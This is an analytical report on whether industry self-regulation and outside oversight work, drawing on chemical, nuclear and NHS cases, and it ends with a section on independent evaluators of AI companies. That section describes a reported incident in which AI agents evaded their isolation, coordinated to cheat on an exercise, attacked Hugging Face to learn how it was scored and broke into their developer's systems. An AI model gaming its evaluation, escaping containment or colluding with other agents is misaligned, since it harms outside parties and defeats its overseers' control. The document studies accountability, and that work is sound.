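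The two results may be compatible. An explosion destroys a company's equipment and kills its workers, so the company has reason to use what it learns from other members about preventing one. Much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people outside the company, so it has less reason to reduce it. If this explains the difference, self-regulation can spread knowledge that companies already want, but it is not a good way to make them take steps they would rather avoid.

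The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded to the criticism by adding outside checks. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005, members had to have an outside auditor certify their systems. King and Lenox had hoped that such a change would let the programme "achieve its promise". *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examined 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

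One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. A plant could have an excellent procedure for setting pollution targets and still set itself easy ones. The American Chemistry Council still relies on audits as evidence. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says nearly 1,200 facilities undergo them and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, a reader cannot tell whether the programme contributed to the reduction.

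### When a promise is more than a symbol

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial sites regulated under the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government that they would look for their own violations and report them. Sites were more likely to keep this promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it.

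These findings suggest that self-regulation is a poor way to reform the worst companies. It worked best for companies already somewhat inclined to comply, and only when they were under surveillance. Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement. Regulators also have reason to distinguish between inspecting a company often and threatening it into a pledge, since a company that signs only to escape a penalty may do nothing more once the threat has passed.

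King later described the conditions more generally. According to *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, effective programmes have some outside power to discipline members, a clear and impartial way of judging compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Responsible Care's many meetings provided the forum, but the programme initially lacked the other two.

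### Millstone and the freedom to raise concerns

INPO did not prevent a collapse of trust at Millstone, a three-reactor station in Connecticut. George Galatis, an engineer there, found that one reactor's spent fuel was going into the cooling pool sooner after shutdown than its licence allowed. He spent years trying to get his employer, Northeast Utilities, and then the NRC to act. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and within weeks all three reactors were out of service. NRC reviews found that the company had often handled employees' concerns badly and had retaliated against some who raised them.

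In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for dealing with safety concerns and protecting those who raised them, and to hire an independent organisation to oversee the plan. The NRC had to approve the organisation, and the overseers had to be people who had not worked on the matters they would judge. They reported to both the NRC and the company. The oversight would last until the company's performance showed that it had corrected the problem.

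Northeast Utilities chose Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed and surveyed staff, examined how managers handled individual cases and presented its findings at public meetings. The company also brought in new leaders for its nuclear business. After managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns in 1997, it set up a board of executives to review serious disciplinary action in advance. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, when the NRC lifted the order, but the third never ran again.

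No single measure can be credited, because the company changed its leaders, procedures and overseers at about the same time. But it had a strong reason to cooperate, since idle reactors earned nothing and it needed the NRC's permission to restart them. Employees could also see the company correct its mistakes in particular cases, which was evidence that a new hotline would not have given them.

The NRC wanted Millstone to have what it calls a safety-conscious work environment. Employees in such an environment can raise safety concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation, and managers deal with those concerns promptly and tell the employee what they decided. This is only part of safety culture, since a plant could welcome every warning and still train its operators badly.

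If the NRC believes that staff at a plant have become afraid to speak up, it can send the company a public "chilling effect letter" asking how it will address the problem. In 2016, the NRC sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority about operators at its Watts Bar plant. The agency can act on a pattern of complaints before anyone has proved retaliation, which makes it much faster than a court. The company still has to convince its staff that it is safe to speak up, and it can respond to the letter with only more training.

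The NRC also accepts concerns, which it calls allegations, directly from workers. A sudden rise in allegations from one plant may mean that people there have stopped trusting their managers. More reports were often a good sign in the hospital and hotline studies, but those studies counted reports made inside the organisation, whereas an employee who writes to the regulator may have already raised the concern with her boss.

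In 2011 the NRC issued a policy statement on safety culture. Lochbaum (2014), who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* that the statement told plant owners what the agency expected but required nothing. In *Chillin' at the NRC*, he reported that 39% of NRC employees did not believe they could take the truth up the chain of command. He compared the agency's survey results with those from the Millstone nuclear plant in 1997–1999 and pointed out that nobody had made the NRC fix its problem.

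### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The leak had been going on for years. Staff had photographed deposits of boric acid and rust on the lid during a shutdown in 2000.

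An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the wider industry had all failed to follow up on what they knew about similar leaks elsewhere. It also found that the NRC had not put together the information it already had. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, traced the problem to managers who had focused on production and done only the minimum that regulations required. The NRC's inspector general criticised the agency's decision to let the plant run until February 2002, although NRC staff had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001. He found that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced the decision.

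This case is stronger evidence against the nuclear model than Millstone. INPO existed partly to make sure that plants learned from one another's leaks, and the NRC was there to step in if they did not. But a second inspector adds little if it relies on the same indicators as the first, and INPO and the NRC could fail together because each saw a plant that ran well and had few obvious problems.

In 2004 INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, and the NRC began to build safety culture into its oversight of plants. The Davis-Besse plant restarted that year, after two years out of service.

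### Do surveys detect a weakening plant?

If managers' priorities caused the trouble at Davis-Besse, a survey of staff might give an earlier warning than equipment records. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) tested this in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for INPO. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to rate statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". They got 2,876 usable responses from 63 American nuclear sites, or 97% of those in operation, and compared each site's average with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

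Sites with better survey scores generally performed better. For the overall score, 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, ranging from −0.26 to −0.45. They are negative because higher figures on the performance measures mean worse performance. In these 13 correlations, the survey score accounted for 7% to 21% of the differences between sites.

| Measure of performance | Correlation with survey score, same year | Correlation, following year |
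|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Workplace injuries | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Morrow and colleagues found that allegations were most consistently linked to what they call a questioning attitude, which means staff promptly identifying and reporting conditions that could affect safety. Where employees saw less of it, more people went to the regulator, both that year and the next. The study avoids part of the halo effect because the same employees did not supply both sets of figures.

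But a single survey cannot show whether culture caused the performance, and the correlations are too modest to predict with much confidence which plant will be the next Davis-Besse. No plant in the sample had a major accident, so the study could not test whether survey scores predict one. Morrow and colleagues also don't give a score below which a culture counts as unhealthy. An AI company could use such a survey to decide where to look more closely, but a good average score would be poor evidence that a model is safe to release.

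### What an AI club would need

People in the AI industry, including a former OpenAI employee, have called for standards like those of nuclear power. Companies already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share research and good practice. To resemble INPO, such an association would need people who know how to train and test the most capable models, with the right to enter members' offices, talk to staff and examine unreleased systems. It would have to compare companies by name in front of all their chief executives. It would also need a regulator that could stop a release, and would have to tell that regulator if a member refused to improve. Without such backing, the association would be more like the early Responsible Care.

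The AI industry meets one of Rees's conditions, because few companies build the most capable models. But competition could make peer inspection harder than it was for nuclear utilities. A utility in Ohio lost no customers when it helped one in Georgia fix a pump, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and a peer inspector might learn how a rival trains its models. Antitrust law is another obstacle because, as King and Lenox note, it often limits how far members of an industry can penalise each other for breaking a collective agreement.

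Competition also weakens the idea that companies are each other's hostages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster at one AI company brings restrictions that cost each rival $10 billion, but each rival gains $15 billion from customers who leave that company. The rivals come out ahead, so they have no financial reason to prevent the disaster. The nuclear arrangement depended on utilities expecting to lose far more from another company's accident than they could gain.

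This objection is serious but not decisive. The club could employ permanent inspectors instead of borrowing them from rivals, and could limit itself to safety tests, security and incidents, leaving out the methods that make a model better. INPO survived after many American states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. By then, however, its members had worked together for years and had seen it save them money.

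Newcomers to nuclear power offer a closer comparison. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Many of the nine were start-ups with Silicon Valley backing. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said such companies are trying to make money and will question anything that does not contribute directly to profit. Some were still years from running a reactor, and others said they might join later. TerraPower, which develops advanced reactors, became an INPO member in July (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

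The NRC is planning fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees was right that INPO's power over its members depends partly on the threat of NRC action, INPO may lose some of that power as the NRC withdraws. An AI regulator that relied on an industry body to justify doing less could weaken that body in the same way.

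## Do appointed guardians make it safer for hospital staff to speak up?

England's National Health Service (NHS) created the role of Freedom to Speak Up guardian to try to end a culture of silence. Since October 2016, every NHS trust, the kind of public body that runs hospitals, has had to appoint one. Staff can go to the guardian if they don't want to approach their manager, or if they have tried that without success. More than 1,500 guardians now work in the NHS and other organisations, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Every Voice Counts* (2026).

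### Ignored warnings at Stafford Hospital

Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, received appalling care. Some went without food, water or help in reaching a toilet. Robert Francis, a barrister who led a public inquiry into the failure to stop this, reported in 2013 that the trust's board had concentrated on its finances and on winning more independence from the government, and had not listened properly to patients or staff. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, had reported that senior nurses were making colleagues falsify waiting times. She told the inquiry that other staff threatened her afterwards.

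The government then asked Francis to examine how the whole NHS treated staff who raised concerns. His *Freedom to Speak Up* review appeared in 2015. The official page *What is the National Guardian's Office?* summarises his conclusion that staff with concerns could not always count on the NHS for encouragement or support, which harmed both them and their patients. In a survey for the review, about 30% of trust staff who had raised a concern said they felt unsafe afterwards. Francis proposed a guardian in every trust and an independent national officer to support the guardians and challenge trusts that handled cases badly.

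### What a guardian can and cannot do

The trust appoints the guardian and pays for the role. Most guardians are employees of the trust, though some trusts buy the service from an outside company. Many guardians do the work alongside another job. The guardian usually answers to the chief executive or another senior manager, and reports to the board in person.

Suppose a nurse believes that her ward has too few staff at night. She tells the guardian, and they agree on who may know her name. The guardian takes the problem to a manager who could solve it, then checks what the manager did and tells her. If the manager does nothing, the guardian can go to the chief executive, a non-executive director or a regulator. But the guardian cannot order more staff, discipline the manager or reverse a punishment, and does not normally investigate the concern.

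In Bovens's terms, the guardian gives staff a route to a forum but is not itself a forum. The role mainly addresses two of the reasons for silence that Milliken and colleagues found in their interviews. It gives a worried employee some protection from her immediate boss, and it makes someone responsible for telling her the result. It helps much less when the concern is about the people who employ the guardian.

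The National Guardian's Office was meant to compensate for this. According to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, it trained guardians, kept a public register of them, gave them confidential advice and answered about 4,000 enquiries a year. Every quarter it collected figures directly from guardians and published them. It also reviewed how particular organisations responded to staff who spoke up and recommended improvements, but it had no legal power to enforce them. Its money came from NHS England, which oversees the health service, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals.

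### Five times as many cases

Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017/18, 20,000 in 2020/21, 32,000 in 2023/24 and 38,000 in 2024/25. NHS trusts employ about 1.5 million people, so the 2024/25 figure is roughly one case for every 40 employees.

The number of cases depends on how many problems staff notice, how many of those they raise, and how many of those they take to a guardian rather than a manager. It may rise because staff trust guardians more, because their working conditions are worse, or because they have given up on their managers. Having more guardians, or more people who have heard of them, would also raise it. As with the drug errors that Edmondson studied, the count alone does not show whether an organisation is healthy or troubled.

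The guardians' returns also show that the share of people who reported anonymously fell from about 18% in 2017/18 to about 10% in 2023/24. This is modest evidence that people who used guardians had become more willing to trust them with their names. But although guardians were created in response to dangers to patients, fewer than a fifth of the cases in 2023/24 involved patient safety or the quality of care. Many more involved poor behaviour by colleagues and managers, which matters to the staff concerned and may also affect patients, since a bullied nurse may hesitate to question a dangerous prescription.

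In about 4% of the 2023/24 cases, or roughly 1,300, the person said they had suffered some disadvantage for speaking up. The true risk is probably higher, because guardians record what people tell them while a case is open, and a manager may pass someone over for promotion a year later. The figure also leaves out anyone too frightened to see a guardian.

### What the staff survey found

Every year the NHS surveys all its staff about speaking up, including those who have never met a guardian. More than 700,000 people took part in 2024. About 62% agreed that they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them in their organisation, and about half were confident that the organisation would address the concern. Both figures were almost the same in 2021. But the share who agreed that they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice fell from about 75% in 2021 to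 just over 71% in 2024.

Cases nearly doubled while staff in general felt no safer speaking up. Most likely, more people learned about guardians or preferred them to managers. Guardians may also have prevented a decline at a time when hospitals faced long waiting lists, strikes and the after-effects of the pandemic.

Fewer staff expected action on their concerns than felt safe raising them, which fits the finding by Sherf and colleagues that protecting people who speak up and getting results are separate problems. A guardian can offer confidentiality immediately but has no money to fix a staffing shortage.

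Research on earlier years was more encouraging. *Openness in the NHS*, an analysis of national staff and patient surveys, found that staff in acute hospitals, which treat urgent and short-term illness, reported more openness over time, but some measures based on the views of mental health patients showed a sustained and worrying trend. The study could not attribute the improvement to Francis's inquiries or the policies that followed, because much else changed at the same time. Guardians are especially hard to assess because every trust had to have one, so there was no comparison group. Introducing guardians in a random order over two or three years would have created one.

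### One title, many different jobs

In 2022, Aled Jones and colleagues published an independent evaluation of the guardian role, funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds research for the NHS. They interviewed 87 guardians by telephone and studied six trusts in depth. They found that trusts had set up and funded the role so differently that the title "guardian" covered several different jobs. Many guardians said they were short of time, which limited how well they could respond to concerns and left them few chances to look for patterns in what staff had told them.

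A trust could thus meet its obligation by giving the title to a busy employee with a few spare hours. Outsiders cannot detect this by checking a website for the guardian's name. The number of hours the guardian is paid for the role would be more informative, because a trust that wants only the appearance of a guardian has little reason to pay for a full-time one.

Senior managers cannot easily tell whether the role is working either. *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness* draws on interviews with 51 people, mostly senior NHS managers but including eight guardians. Interviewees expected organisations to have "dark spots", where poor care continued because staff were reluctant to mention it. One interviewee from an acute hospital thought the hospital was probably doing better than others, but admitted having no way to know, because staff who are reluctant to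 speak up are hard to identify.

The work is also hard on the guardians, who hear distressing stories and may have to confront the executives who have power over their jobs. Gowpen's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026), a submission based on a survey of guardians, reports that they feel privileged to do the work but often lack the support that official guidance recommends.

### When the warning had already reached the top

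Deaths on the neonatal unit at the Countess of Chester Hospital, in north-west England, rose in 2015 and 2016, and senior doctors began to suspect that someone was deliberately harming babies. Juries later convicted a nurse, Lucy Letby, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder others. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, is considering her case. A public inquiry led by the judge Kathryn Thirlwall examined the hospital's response to the doctors but did not review the convictions. According to Patient Safety Learning, Thirlwall said before finishing her report that, whatever happened to the convictions, she would identify a total failure of safeguarding, which means protecting patients from abuse or harm.

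The Thirlwall Inquiry reported in September 2026, and the health secretary, Yvette Cooper, described its findings to Parliament in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026). It found that clinicians had raised the possibility of deliberate harm early, but the hospital repeatedly failed to act or to call the police. Nobody seemed to understand that the safeguarding rules applied to a suspicion about a colleague, though in Thirlwall's words, "Suspicion is enough." She also described "an exercise in spin" to avoid involving the police, and concluded that earlier action would have saved some babies.

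Chris Ham, who has served on the boards of several NHS organisations, writes in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (2026) that the inquiry found the chief executive, medical director and nursing director were unwilling to take the doctors' concerns seriously and acted to protect the hospital's reputation. At an extraordinary meeting in July 2016, the board accepted the executives' proposals. One non-executive director objected that the nurse might endanger patients even under supervision, but the others thought the executives had done enough. The board did not change its mind about involving the police until May 2017.

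The board made that decision before trusts had to have guardians, so the case is weak evidence of how well guardians do their job, but it does show a limit of the role. The doctors had overcome their fear and raised their concern with the most senior people in the hospital, who did not act. A guardian would have taken the same concern to the same executives, or to a board that depended on them for information. The other possible route was through outside bodies, which also failed. The inquiry criticised the CQC for failing to consider the data and ask the right questions. It also found that the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, which the hospital had brought in to review the unit, should have known at once that the matter needed to go to the police.

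Ham thinks the inquiry was too lenient with the board, which is ultimately responsible for failures in care under the NHS's code. Non-executive directors typically work three or four days a month and often lack clinical knowledge, so they struggle to challenge what executives tell them. He would give boards more training and more members with clinical expertise before changing national bodies.

The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends a one-page protocol that leaves managers less discretion when someone suspects a health professional of deliberately harming a patient. Managers must act at once on any suspicion that staff raise in good faith, whether or not they believe it and even if the person raising it is unsure. The only exception is a concern that is obviously irrational or malicious, and the manager must record that judgement. The hospital will probably first move the suspected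 person away from patients during an investigation. This may be hard on an innocent employee, but it protects patients before the hospital has to decide who is right. An AI company could similarly commit to delaying a release whenever a qualified engineer reports a specified danger, and then investigating.

The Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) heard proposals about guardians, including reviewing whether the organisations where they work should employ them directly, and making one body responsible for enforcing the handling of staff concerns.

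### The end of the National Guardian's Office

The government had already chosen a different course. In July 2025 a review of patient safety bodies by Penny Dash, a doctor and health service leader, recommended transferring the National Guardian's Office's responsibilities to the organisations that employ guardians, and its national work to NHS England. The Office closed on 30 June 2026. Guardians remain, and the Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain* (2025) reported that the role would stay in the standard NHS contract for 2026/27.

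| Task | Before the closure | After the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Listing guardians | The Office kept a national register | Each organisation lists its own on its website |
| Supplying figures on cases | Guardians sent them to the Office | Trusts send them to NHS England |
| Advising guardians in confidence | The Office | A team at NHS England |
| Reviewing how organisations handle cases | The Office, occasionally | No separate reviews; NHS England shares general lessons |
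| Training after the initial course | The Office provided refresher courses | Each employer is responsible |

There is a reasonable case for the change. Hospital leaders decide whether staff who speak up are heard, and a separate national office may let them treat listening to staff as someone else's job. NHS England can also combine guardians' figures with staff surveys and patient safety data, which might help it spot a failing ward sooner. Many of the people it consulted said the Office's reviews had not yet had the intended effect, and some welcomed the greater authority that NHS England would bring.

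Opponents mainly worry about independence. Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises a *Health Service Journal* report in which experts warned of a "chilling effect" on staff. A petition, *Protect Patient Safety and closure of the National Guardians Office*, argues that the Office protected guardians' independence and moral authority. The petition may overstate what guardians have lost, since they always worked for their trusts and the Office depended on NHS England and the CQC for money. But a guardian in dispute with her chief executive could at least seek advice from people who did not also manage the health service. NHS England promises to keep its advisers suitably separate from the staff who handle whistleblowers' disclosures, but some people it consulted feared that guardians would hesitate to approach a regulator.

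Trusts now submit their own case numbers, though their guardians still provide the data. This change deserves more attention than it has received, because a trust may be embarrassed by the number it has to report. NHS England has also paused national data collection from general practices and private providers for 2026/27, so it will know less about speaking up in places where one guardian may cover several small employers.

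The CQC is supposed to provide the outside check. Its inspectors will verify trusts' arrangements for guardians and consider whether leaders ensure that guardians are properly trained. They would learn more by asking staff what happened to the last few people who raised a concern. The CQC inspected the Countess of Chester in February 2016, months after doctors there began to worry.

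## Can an outside evaluator chosen by the company be believed?

An NHS guardian who criticises a hospital depends on that hospital for a salary. An outside evaluator has a different employer but can face a similar conflict, because the company it examines often decides whether to hire it, what it may see and whether to invite it back. If it reports bad news, it may lose the client. It can avoid this without lying, by picking a lenient test or calling a worrying result inconclusive.

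Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, since companies pay for their own audits. But they work to detailed standards, and if they approve false accounts, investors can sue them and regulators can bar them from the profession. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable licence that a regulator could take away.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this conflict matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat already required highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it.

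The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to some factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
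- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory complied when it did not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time became more truthful only where the new rules applied. The old system therefore made ordinary auditors dishonest, so replacing them with better people would probably not have solved the problem.

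Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and those plants now had reason to expect that it would learn of theirs.

An example with invented figures shows how the changes support each other. Suppose a factory's business is worth $50,000 to an auditor over the coming years, and honestly reporting a violation loses that business half the time. Honesty then costs the auditor $25,000 on average. If a false report has a 2% chance of exposure, and exposure costs $200,000, lying costs $4,000 on average. Random assignment removes the cost of honesty, because the factory can no longer choose another auditor. Checking one report in five raises the expected cost of lying to $40,000.

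The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also concerned pollution, which a second engineer could measure again with the same equipment, whereas two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about whether an AI model is likely to deceive its developer. An auditor in Gujarat could put a probe in the chimney, but an AI evaluator can't examine an unreleased model unless the company provides it. Even an evaluator that refuses all payment therefore depends on the company for access.

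### Six days at OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 tested that dependence. OpenAI had given a cybersecurity exercise to many AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find out how the exercise was scored. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

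OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. The figures above come from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August.

OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. It set seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded similar incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent a repetition. The team could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI had been careless or had fixed the problem, which is what an accountability arrangement is meant to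 establish.

Within those limits, the researchers saw more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, selected by a simpler and broader search. OpenAI would have had little reason to provide the extra time and data if it had wanted only a friendly report.

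They also checked whether the records were complete by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat because it did not rely on OpenAI's assurance that the data were complete. But they had only OpenAI's word for some other facts, including that nobody had edited the transcripts before handing them over.

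About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The investigators could not run this model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5% of the agents, do much of the analysis. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. Wijk and colleagues admit that they could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol.

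METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators could say where redactions mattered, and they stood by their conclusions. But they also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction.

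Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about the report in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One complained that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another thought the report shouldn't be called independent, since the investigators' access to future incidents depended on OpenAI's goodwill. A third found it much better than the company's account alone. All three have a point. The report is good evidence about what the agents did, but because of the terms under which the researchers worked, it is no evidence of how well OpenAI was managed.

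OpenAI published its own 37-page account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. In it, the company says it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR's team did not see this report before publication or check its claims, so readers should not take the two reports as confirming each other.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). No court has yet tested that allegation. A lawsuit can reach the matters that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation, because a judge can order a company to produce documents and make its executives answer questions under oath. But lawsuits are slow, and a settlement could leave much of the evidence secret.

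### Promises of access

Before these events, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that this is too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, as happened in July. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator can't learn just by testing the model.

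In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, and committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not its rivals did. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access.

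On 29 September, Anthropic and OpenAI both signed a White House agreement that followed, the Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, so a company that breaks this pledge may be embarrassed but won't be fined.

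Voluntary promises still have some value. Companies can make them in weeks, whereas legislation can take years, and journalists and employees can then hold a company to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues similarly that people should welcome OpenAI's later programme because nobody forced the company to start it. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, takes the opposite view of Amodei's proposal. He argues that companies cannot opt out of real regulation, and that societies normally let industries regulate themselves only in entertainment, such as through age ratings for films. He overlooks nuclear power, where the industry also regulated itself, though with a strong regulator behind it.

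The accord's wording is also so loose that a company can "partner with" an evaluator for six weeks on one narrow question and plausibly claim to have kept its pledge. A weak common standard can make it easier for a company to abandon a stronger one of its own. Mowshowitz noticed that when OpenAI announced its programme, it cited the accord but not Altman's more demanding promise.

### What the two companies agreed to

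Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The company is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. It uses outsiders because it can't publish safety information that would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions.

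OpenAI announced its "first phase" on 16 November, the day California sued. It chose four organisations for separate projects:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice if they tried.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
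- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will monitor training and help to debug it. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms for METR at Anthropic appear in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company's announcement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of OpenAI's terms. Apollo Research set out its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and an accompanying thread.

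| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices; six METR staff | Four projects, each limited to particular models, data or questions |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses their models free | Transluce takes no money; OpenAI covers computing costs and workspace |
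| Conflict rules | Evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Transluce: any non-public information. Apollo Research: confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputes | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Transluce can appeal to executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
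| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models |

On paper, Anthropic gives its evaluators more access. METR's staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's scheme is better in that its evaluators have somewhere to appeal. Transluce will also give the board's Safety and Security Committee an unredacted version of its findings. In Bovens's terms, the committee is a forum that could question the company's executives, though only if its members are willing.

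Both schemes improve on OpenAI's earlier arrangements. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it reviewed and approved outside evaluators' publications. Under the contract excerpts it released, even the agreement's terms were confidential. A year later, Apollo Research and Transluce can describe the conditions they work under and explain how these limit their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least ask why.

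Anthropic's terms changed in a similar way. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence a report, because the reviewers know from the start that the company could block publication if it dislikes what they write.

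### How far OpenAI fell short

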